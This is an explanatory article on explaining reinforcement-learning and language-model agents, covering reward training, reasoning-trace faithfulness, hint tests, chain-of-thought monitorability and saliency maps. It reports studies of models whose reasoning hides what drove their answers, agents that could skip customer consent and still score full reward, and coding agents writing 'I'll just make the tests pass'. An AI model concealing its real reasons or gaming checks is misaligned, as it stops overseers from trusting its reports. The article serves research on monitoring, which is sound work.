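# What explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents offer for language-model agents

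## Reinforcement-learning agents, language-model agents and their explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to train agents to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. Most of these agents are neural networks, and nobody can read a network's internal numbers and tell why it made a particular move, so researchers developed a field called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

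Developers now train language models this way too. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), they began around 2022 by fitting single replies to human preferences, moved on to mathematics and programming problems, and since 2024 have trained models on tasks that take many steps and involve software tools. A model trained on such tasks is a language-model agent. It usually writes out some reasoning in plain language before it acts, and many people read that text as an explanation of its behavior, which researchers studying earlier reinforcement-learning agents had to construct themselves. How far they are right to do so depends on details of both kinds of agent.

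### The basic terms, on a small game

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, sets out the standard definitions with their formulas. They are easiest to follow in an invented game. A robot stands at a fork. It can take a coin worth 2 points on the left, which ends the game, or follow a path on the right to a bridge with a chest worth 10 points on the far side. At the bridge, the robot can cross or turn back. Crossing succeeds six times in ten; otherwise a plank breaks and the robot loses 5 points. Turning back scores nothing. The game ends after either choice.

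A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. (If the agent sees only part of the state, that part is an *observation*.) An *action* is a move available to the agent, and the *reward* is the number it receives after the move. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, usually given as probabilities. Suppose that this robot goes left or right with equal probability at the fork and crosses the bridge on three of every four visits. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one play of the game, such as fork, right, bridge, cross. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, although many methods give later rewards less weight.

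The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Crossing the bridge has an action value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, and turning back has an action value of 0. The *value* of a state, V, is the average of its action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action, so the bridge has a value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Going right at the fork earns no reward itself but leads to the bridge, so its action value is 3. Going left has an action value of 2, which gives the fork a value of 2.5. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, A = Q − V, so going right has an advantage of +0.5 and going left has an advantage of −0.5.

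Someone explaining the robot can misread these numbers in two ways. First, an action value depends on what the agent will do later. If the robot always crossed when it reached the bridge, going right at the fork would be worth 4 instead of 3, although nothing at the fork had changed. Second, all these quantities are averages. Crossing has an advantage of +1, yet in four crossings out of ten the plank breaks and the return is −5. Someone who sees one such run and calls the crossing a mistake has confused a return with an action value.

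### Three classical methods

Unlike the robot's policy, the policy of a network that plays from screen pixels can't be stated in one sentence. Saulières groups attempts to explain such networks by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or a single action. Three methods have been especially influential.

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the input that an action depends on most, such as regions of a game screen. For the robot, it might highlight the bridge and leave the sky unmarked.

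A *policy summary* is a small selection or description of an agent's behaviour that researchers use to show how the agent behaves in general. A viewer who saw a few clips of the robot at the fork and at the bridge would know nearly everything about how it behaves.

*Reward decomposition* splits the expected reward into named parts to show what the agent was trading off. The value of 4 for crossing the bridge becomes +6 from the chest and −2 from the broken plank.

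### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it already has the form of a policy. Reinforcement learning adds a reward and a way of changing the probabilities in response to it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a recipe that many others have since used. For each question the model writes 16 separate outputs. A simple program scores them: it compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs a piece of code against tests, and it adds a reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Each output then gets a score relative to its group:

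advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes the tokens of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely, with limits on how much the model can change. DeepSeek used this method to raise the score of R1-Zero, an early version of the model, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

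Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek trained additional models to supply the reward for these tasks, including one trained on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness. This helpfulness model graded only the final summary for the user, while a separate safety model graded the whole response, including the reasoning.

Agents need a longer version of the same loop, because they act several times before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on puzzles and a simulated web shop. In each round, the model played 16 runs from each of 8 starting situations, with up to five turns per run. Each turn contained reasoning followed by an action. In the simpler of their two main variants, they compared each run's total reward with those of the other runs from the same starting situation, and used the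 result as the advantage of every token in the run.

### An agent that rebooks flights

An invented airline agent illustrates this. Its setting follows the airline part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where a second language model plays the customer and the agent can reach the airline's database only through tools. The tool names are from the successor benchmark, as *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists them.

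A customer has a ticket from Chicago to Boston for Friday afternoon. She writes that she now has to fly on Thursday evening and will pay at most $100 more. The airline's rules require the agent to get her agreement before changing anything.

In a good run, the agent first calls `get_reservation_details`, and the result shows an ordinary economy ticket with one checked bag. It calls `search_direct_flight` for Thursday and gets two evening flights, one at 18:10 for $140 more and one at 20:45 for $60 more. It then writes to itself: "The 18:10 is over her limit. The 20:45 costs $60 more, so it fits." It proposes the later flight, and the customer agrees. The agent then calls `update_reservation_flights` and tells her the change has gone through. The reward is 1 if the final database holds the right booking and 0 otherwise.

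Yao and colleagues score their tasks in much the same way, and write each task so that only one final database is correct. They acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward even if it changes an order without the customer's explicit agreement. The rebooking agent would likewise get the same score if it skipped its question to the customer.

Suppose a developer trains this agent on groups of 16 runs, and four runs in one group end with the right booking. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the four successes each get an advantage of +1.73 and the twelve failures −0.58. One of the failures may have found the right flight, obtained the customer's agreement and then entered the wrong date in the last call. Every token in that run gets the same negative advantage, so training discourages the sensible search as much as the wrong date. Zhang stresses that this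 problem gets much worse in longer runs, noting that agents' runs commonly take from 10 to more than 100 turns and that one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

"Advantage" has also changed meaning. In the robot's game, it compared the expected result of one action with the average for that state. In group-based training, it compares the result of a whole run with the results of the other runs in its group, so a high advantage on a token is weak evidence that the token helped.

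### What counts as a state and an action in text

There was only one sensible way to divide the robot's trajectory into actions, but text can be divided in several. Zhang distinguishes the levels of token, segment, turn and whole run. Three of the possible divisions matter most for explanations.

| Unit of action | State before it | In the rebooking run |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The prompt and all text so far | "20" in "20:45" |
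| Reasoning step | The same, up to the start of the step | The sentence that rules out the 18:10 flight |
| Turn, often ending in a tool call | The conversation and tool results so far, plus a database that the agent sees only in part | The reasoning about the two flights together with the proposal to the customer |

When each action is a single token, the next state is the old text plus that token. The next state is harder to predict when each action is a whole turn. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden state of τ-bench into the database and the customer's situation. The tools respond predictably to a given call, but the simulated customer may answer the same message differently each time and reveal her wishes gradually.

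Actions also differ in kind. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates those that only produce text from those that fetch information or change the environment. If an agent mistakenly writes "18:10" in its reasoning, it can correct itself on the next line, but if it makes the same mistake in a call to `update_reservation_flights`, it moves a passenger to a flight she did not want.

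Which part of a run looks important depends on the unit being scored, so a claim that an action mattered is incomplete unless it names the unit. *VETTA* (2026), a training method that jointly assigns advantages to turns and tokens, gives an example from a simulated household in which the agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent goes to a desk, picks up the book and uses the lamp, and these three turns get advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. The pickup gets the highest advantage, but within that command the method raises the word "take" by 0.18 and lowers the word "from" by 0.70.

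### The reasoning trace and the transcript

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. In the rebooking run, it includes the two sentences about the $100 limit. The *transcript* is the full record of the run: the reasoning trace, the tool calls, the tool results and the messages to the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in this sense and distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. In its example, a flight agent reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

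The tool calls logged in a transcript show what the agent did. The trace may also include the agent's stated reason for a call, but the log alone is not enough to tell whether that reason is accurate.

Outsiders cannot always see the trace, either. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the thinking text its Claude models return is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of the models return no thinking text by default. The summary is also written by a model.

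### An explanation that the agent reads back

Most classical explanations are produced outside the agent. A researcher computes a saliency map or selects clips after the agent is built, and the agent never receives the result. Reward decomposition is a partial exception. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that it is part of the agent's own decision model, whereas saliency maps are computed afterwards. The agent uses the separate reward terms to choose its action, but it doesn't receive the chart that shows those terms to a person, so hiding the chart would not change what the agent does next.

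A reasoning trace is an input. *CM2* (2026) writes the step out formally: given the history h, the model first produces reasoning z, and then produces an action a given both h and z. The probability of an action is therefore an average over all the traces that the model might have written at that point:

P(a | h) = Σ P(z | h) × P(a | h, z), summed over all z

Suppose 80% of the rebooking agent's possible traces settle on the 20:45 flight. The agent proposes this flight 95% of the time after such a trace and 20% of the time after any other, so it proposes the flight in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of runs. If someone replaces the trace, the probability becomes 95% or 20%, depending on whether the new trace settles on that flight. Changing a picture of the robot's bridge could not affect the robot's behaviour in this way.

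Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Anything the person needs to remember has to go on the board, but much of the mental work never appears there, and the person can use private abbreviations. Levy and colleagues argue that a model's tokens are likewise the only thing that carries information from one computation to the next. (For an agent, the environment also carries information, since a changed booking, for example, stays changed.) They conclude that text can be necessary for a computation without explaining it. They give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14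 to calculate 42, but that list doesn't explain how it does so.

The feedback has limits. One is that a trace need not determine the action that follows it. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that held a model's reasoning constant up to its first tool call and sampled 16 continuations from that point. A second language model grouped the resulting calls by intent, and they fell into more than one group. Developers also choose how long a trace stays in the input. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps earlier reasoning while the model works through its tool calls and drops it when the user sends a new message, but keeps the calls and their results. Its successor, V4, keeps the reasoning across user messages too when tools are in use, according to the DeepSeek text quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). Under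 the V3.2 rule, the rebooking agent's two sentences about the price limit would be gone once the customer said yes, and the agent would have to make the booking call from the rest of the conversation.

Training also affects the trace. When a run scores above its group's average, the update makes its reasoning tokens more likely along with its tool calls, whether or not the reasoning was accurate. A second rebooking agent might have learned to take whichever flight comes last in the search results. On this customer's request, it would also propose the 20:45, could write the same two sentences beforehand, and would receive the same reward of 1. The two agents' transcripts for this customer could be identical, but the agents differ in *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the behaviour.

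## Faithfulness and plausibility: when a reasoning trace explains an action

One of the two rebooking agents compares prices, and the other goes by list order. Their reasoning is equally convincing but true of only one of them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual process.

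We could distinguish the agents by changing the order of the search results. If the $140 flight came last, the price-checking agent would still propose the $60 one, but the list-order agent would propose the $140 flight and might write an equally fluent sentence about why the earlier departure was worth the money. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the list-order agent wrote "I take whichever flight is last", most readers would assume something had gone wrong with the text.

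People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even if people make better decisions with an explanation, that does not show it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues that a test of faithfulness must be one the explanation could fail. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass every such test, because explanations simplify, so they prefer to measure how faithful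 an explanation is for a given model and task.

Plausible but unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning in one of them that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these runs, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible alone, but they are inconsistent, because the first depends on comparing places on different continents.

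Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.49% of 4,834 pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They acknowledge that the reversed wording might instead make a model recall different facts. Against this, they could partly detect the leaning in a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning.

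### From prompt to trace to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness more precisely. They divide a run into the prompt P, the reasoning trace C and the answer A. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace (P → C → A), and unfaithful when the prompt also influences the answer directly (P → A). They derive three requirements from this distinction.

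*Sufficiency* means that the trace contains the information that determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low. For example, "The 20:45 costs $60 more, so it fits" makes it fairly clear what the agent will propose, while "both flights have their advantages" does not.

*Completeness* means that the prompt influences the answer only through the trace. Formally, I(P; A | C), the information the prompt still provides about the answer once the trace is known, is close to zero. Suppose that after the same trace, an agent proposes the 20:45 flight 95% of the time if the search listed it last and 50% of the time if it was listed first. If both orders are equally common, knowing the order provides about 0.21 bits of information out of a possible 1, so some of the list's influence bypasses the trace.

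*Necessity* means that changing the trace changes the answer. Establishing this requires an experiment, not just transcripts. The rebooking agent meets this requirement because its proposal changed sharply when someone replaced its trace.

These requirements are hard to measure. Jia and colleagues tested several measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, whose traces acknowledged a planted hint at rates of 89.4% and 54.3%, respectively. Measures based on a separate model's uncertainty and on the answer's sensitivity to small changes ranked the two models in the expected order. A measure that compared the answer with and without access to the trace reversed that order.

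Even a trace that meets all three requirements can give a false reason. Suppose the list-order agent settles on the last flight while writing its trace, names that flight there with an invented remark about the price, and then proposes whichever flight the trace names. The trace determines the proposal, the order of the list has no further effect, and a different trace would lead to a different proposal, but the remark about the price is still false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring a faithful explanation to identify all the important causes and correctly describe how they led to the decision.

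### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a trace "informative" or "faithful" may mean that it affects the answer, that it states the reasons for the answer, or that a reader can use it to detect a problem. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

A trace can affect the answer without stating any reasons. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Conversely, an agent might choose a flight for its price before writing anything, then correctly report that reason in text that has no effect on the choice. Such a trace fails the necessity requirement, but it is a true account of the decision. A saliency map would also fail, since the agent never receives it as input. The requirement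 therefore applies to a trace's role in the computation, and explanations in general do not have to meet it.

Researchers call the usefulness of a trace for detecting problems *monitorability*. A coding agent that writes "I'll just make the tests pass" has revealed something important, even if the rest of its trace is a poor account of how it wrote the code. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggested that they might.

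### The hint test

The usual test of whether a trace states the reasons for an answer is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the arrangement.

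Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the influence of the hint.

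The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the trace does so. Young used six types of hint. One, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five produced 10,276 cases.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A statement that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
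| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in formatting tags | 69.9% |
| Grader | A statement that the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

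These percentages depend a good deal on how the traces are checked. For the figures above, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. Young also used a procedure that searched for keywords first and passed only the unclear cases to other language models. That procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for the professor's opinion it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. A keyword search counts a trace even if it mentions the professor only in passing.

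The wording of the hints probably matters too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young later found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher figure is therefore not evidence of progress.

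Young also searched the traces and the final answers for words related to the hints. About 87.5% of the traces contained such words, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who can read only the final answer would miss most of what the traces reveal.

### What the hint test cannot show

A trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this by sampling many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for the small models when the hint was in metadata or visual markings. Zaman and Srivastava infer from the first result that the model often leaves the hint out for lack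 of space. They may be right, but someone monitoring an agent usually has only one trace to read, so an acknowledgment that would appear only in other samples doesn't help them.

In their second, more revealing experiment, they took traces that a model had written under the hint's influence but that did not mention it, and placed them after the same question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the traces carried part of the hint's effect without mentioning it. The study's exact rates deserve some caution because the language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall.

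Even a high score is limited evidence of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues note that a model that acknowledges the hint may still include steps that played no part in the answer, or leave out other causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and check for one kind of behaviour, so they cover only influences that the researcher thought of. The list-order agent would pass a test that used professors' opinions and answer keys as hints if it always mentioned them, even if it never mentioned list order.

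Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that no test that only changes something and observes the answer can distinguish a faithful trace from one that plays no causal role if both produce the same pattern of responses. They also found that an automatic detector of unfaithfulness often gives conflicting verdicts on the same material. More than 80% of this instability came from random variation between runs, so a single verdict on a trace is weak evidence of whether it is faithful.

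### The trace as working state

Zaman and Srivastava's second experiment fits well with the view of Levy and colleagues, who compared a trace to notes on a whiteboard. Unlike a report of what has already happened, working state such as these notes only has to help with what comes next, and several quite different computations could produce the same words.

The model may not use those words in their ordinary sense either. Levy and colleagues imagine a variant of their Catalan-number program that adds 10 to each number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. It would work just as well, but it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and a reader who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about every one. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise serve a purpose other than the apparent one. They want researchers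 to decode traces as state instead of reading them as English.

The program shows that a private code is possible, but not that models commonly use one. Levy and colleagues do cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers. METR also prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad instead of a narrative, but is much more hopeful about what people can learn from reading it. The two positions are compatible, because a trace may be useless as an account of how a model reached a decision and still reveal a serious flaw in what it plans to do.

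### When a task cannot be done without the trace

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen and colleagues, includes hints such as a professor's answer, which a model can copy with almost no reasoning. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant therefore argued that results about such hints reveal little about the cases that matter most for safety, such as a model working out how to deceive its developers. A plan like that may take more steps than the model can complete without writing some of them down.

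A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If a task needs more consecutive steps than that, intermediate results have to pass through the trace, so the trace cannot be a justification added to an answer the model had already found. Emmons and colleagues (2025) developed this argument and concluded that the trace becomes monitorable in these cases. When they tested such tasks, monitors caught nearly everything they were meant to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between reasoning that a task requires and justification added afterwards.

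Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept that such a trace is not an afterthought but deny that it must reveal every important influence. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of patients with thyroid conditions and asked for a diagnosis. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. They then removed one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis:

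R = (success rate with the item − success rate without it) / success rate with the item

If the success rate dropped from 50% to 40%, for instance, R would be 20%, and the item must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The reasoning traces almost never used either item.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry passed through the trace, although neither was mentioned there by name. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used these items only at the last moment, after doing its other reasoning in the trace. For each item, they kept a trace written without it, added the item to the record, and asked for the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for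 the thyroxine entry.

The study covered models with at most 31 billion parameters and tasks in which nobody was hiding anything. Its findings are also compatible with part of the original argument. Bürger and colleagues expect a trace to reveal an influence that itself takes many consecutive steps to work out, and think that Emmons and colleagues probably tested tasks of that kind. A rebooking agent that has to add up fares and fees for a six-flight trip will probably have to write the sums down, but it can slightly favour one airline throughout without ever writing that it does.

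### From reasoning to decision to action: a poker experiment

Agents add a further step because they have to carry out what they decide. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used simulated Texas Hold'em poker to examine whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then makes the move it decided on. Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

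When the agents stated their decision on a separate labelled line, as Wang had told them to, it almost always matched their move. The mismatch was 0.7% for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses included the line. A program that instead searched the agents' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Nearly all of this apparent unfaithfulness came from the way the program read the text. It took the last move mentioned as the decision, so it would read "raising is stronger, though I could call here" as a decision to call.

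The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In a separate run, each agent had to write down its *equity* (its estimated chance of winning the hand) and the *pot odds* (the cost of staying in, divided by the pot plus that cost) before deciding. It also had to restate a rule from its instructions: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

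In one hand, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. A player would face those odds if they had to put in 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50, since 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above the raising threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, but Haiku called. Its stated reason was that calling was profitable but its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents.

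With those invented stakes, and ignoring later bets, calling would gain 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average, so Haiku's conclusion that the call was profitable was correct. The mistake in its reasoning was setting aside the rule it had just written down. This is a failure of logic more than of disclosure, because a reader can see both the rule and the reason for departing from it.

Wang found such cases in 218 of Haiku's 1,928 complete responses (11.3%) and in 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Haiku's departures, 99.5% were in the cautious direction. In a new experiment, the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% when Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand.

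The result is not entirely independent of whether the rule is good poker, although Wang presents it that way because it compares the agent only with itself. The cases come from decisions that already differed from the move recommended by an outside reference, so they leave out departures from the rule that agreed with the reference. The rule also requires a raise very readily, and any departure from a required raise counts as cautious. The near-uniform direction of the departures may therefore reflect the rule as much as the model. The finding about labelled decisions is more reliable, and a developer can use it to check whether an agent does what it decided by having the agent write its decision in a fixed format.

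Even when an agent's stated decision closely matches its action, the match doesn't show why the agent made that decision. The list-order agent, which chooses by position in the list, would also write "propose the 20:45" and then propose it.

### Is a trace better than a saliency map because the agent uses it?

Many people feel that a trace must explain more than a saliency map does. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

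1. The agent reads its trace before it acts, but never sees a saliency map.
2. The reasoning that decides the action therefore passes through the trace.
3. The words in the trace mean to the agent what they mean to the reader.
4. So the trace explains the action better than a saliency map does.

An agent takes its trace as input by design, but its answer may not depend on the trace. Zaman and Srivastava replaced whole traces with three dots, using only cases in which the trace had not mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% for one of the small models, so it often stayed the same. This may be because the questions were easy, but if so, whether an agent depends on its trace has to be checked task by task.

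The trace may also leave out some of the reasoning that decides the action. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network partly used a kind of lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside other features for the addition. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A defender of the trace can answer that no explanation lists everything, and Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful one may simplify. The dispute is then about whether the missing part was important, as it clearly was for the patients in the thyroid experiment.

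Levy and colleagues' shifted numbers are evidence against the claim about shared meaning, as are the traces that carried a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. There is also good evidence for the claim. Bürger and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading their traces in the ordinary way, so the words must have carried much of their normal meaning. This supports using traces to detect problems more than it supports treating them as a full account of an agent's reasons.

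Finally, the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because something can be part of a computation without being a good explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each word when it processes the others. These weights are part of the computation, and many researchers treated them as explanations until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim.

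A trace can describe a plan or an option the agent rejected, which a saliency map cannot. A map shows only which parts of the input influenced the choice, but sometimes that is what a reader needs. For example, an accurate map of the list-order agent's choice would leave the customer's $100 limit unmarked, even though the agent's trace gives that limit as the reason.

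## Saliency: crediting an action to parts of the input

A saliency map scores the parts of an agent's input. On a game screen the parts are pixels or objects, and for a language model they are words, sentences or whole turns. To get a score, a method alters one part and measures how the agent's output changes. Methods differ in what they alter and in what they measure, so two maps of the same decision can measure different things.

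### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest method uses the gradient. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it as

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

Jacobian saliency is the rate at which the value of action a changes as each pixel of the state s changes slightly. It takes little compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) object in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that these tiny changes may not match anything that could happen on the screen, and that people find the resulting maps hard to read.

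Greydanus and colleagues blur the screen instead, one small region at a time. They blend the frame I with a blurred copy of itself, using a soft round mask M centred on the region, and compare the policy's logits (its raw scores for the actions, before it turns them into probabilities):

I′ = I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M

S = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, makes the agent less certain where the ball is. To test the method, the researchers trained some agents on screens with added "hint pixels" that showed an expert's preferred move, and others on screens where those pixels were random. Both groups played equally convincingly, but their saliency maps were clearly different. This is unusually good evidence for a saliency method, because the researchers knew in advance that the first group had learned to use the hint pixels.

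Iyer and colleagues also mask whole objects. They paint over an object with the background colour to get a new state s′, and score the object by Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a). A positive score means the object raises the value of the action.

Both methods can credit things that have little to do with the choice. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps a black rook and queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board changes the values of all the moves, so both methods mark it as important. Their alternative, SARFA, counts only effects specific to the chosen action â:

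1. Turn the action values into shares: P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions.
2. Change one feature and compute the fall in the chosen action's share: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Compute the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after. Measure how far they moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard distance between probability distributions, and set K = 1 / (1 + D).
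4. Combine the two: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The score is low if the change affects all actions equally (Δp is small) or mostly changes the other actions relative to one another (K is small).

Suppose the robot at the fork can now go right to the bridge, go left to the coin, or wait. A dog guards the coin, and according to a sign, the robot will get 2 extra points whatever it does. The network assigns the three options values of 5, 4 and 2, so the robot goes right. A researcher then hides one thing at a time. The "squared change" column shows the result of Greydanus and colleagues' formula, with action values in place of logits.

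| Hidden | New values (right, left, wait) | Object masking | Squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 2, 4, 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Sign | 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog | 5, 6, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

For the chest, the share of going right falls from 0.71 to 0.11, so Δp is 0.60. The balance between left and wait stays the same, so K is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75.

The squared change ranks the sign first, although the sign is no reason to go right. SARFA gives the sign zero. The dog is a harder case because hiding it makes the robot switch to the coin without changing the value of going right. Object masking therefore gives the dog no credit. SARFA gives it 0.60, which is surprisingly high for a method designed to discount features that affect the choice by changing the values of other actions. K falls only to 0.93 here because it depends on the balance between left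 and wait, and waiting was never a serious option. The dog arguably deserves the credit because it is part of why the robot preferred the bridge to the coin, even though it does nothing to make the bridge attractive.

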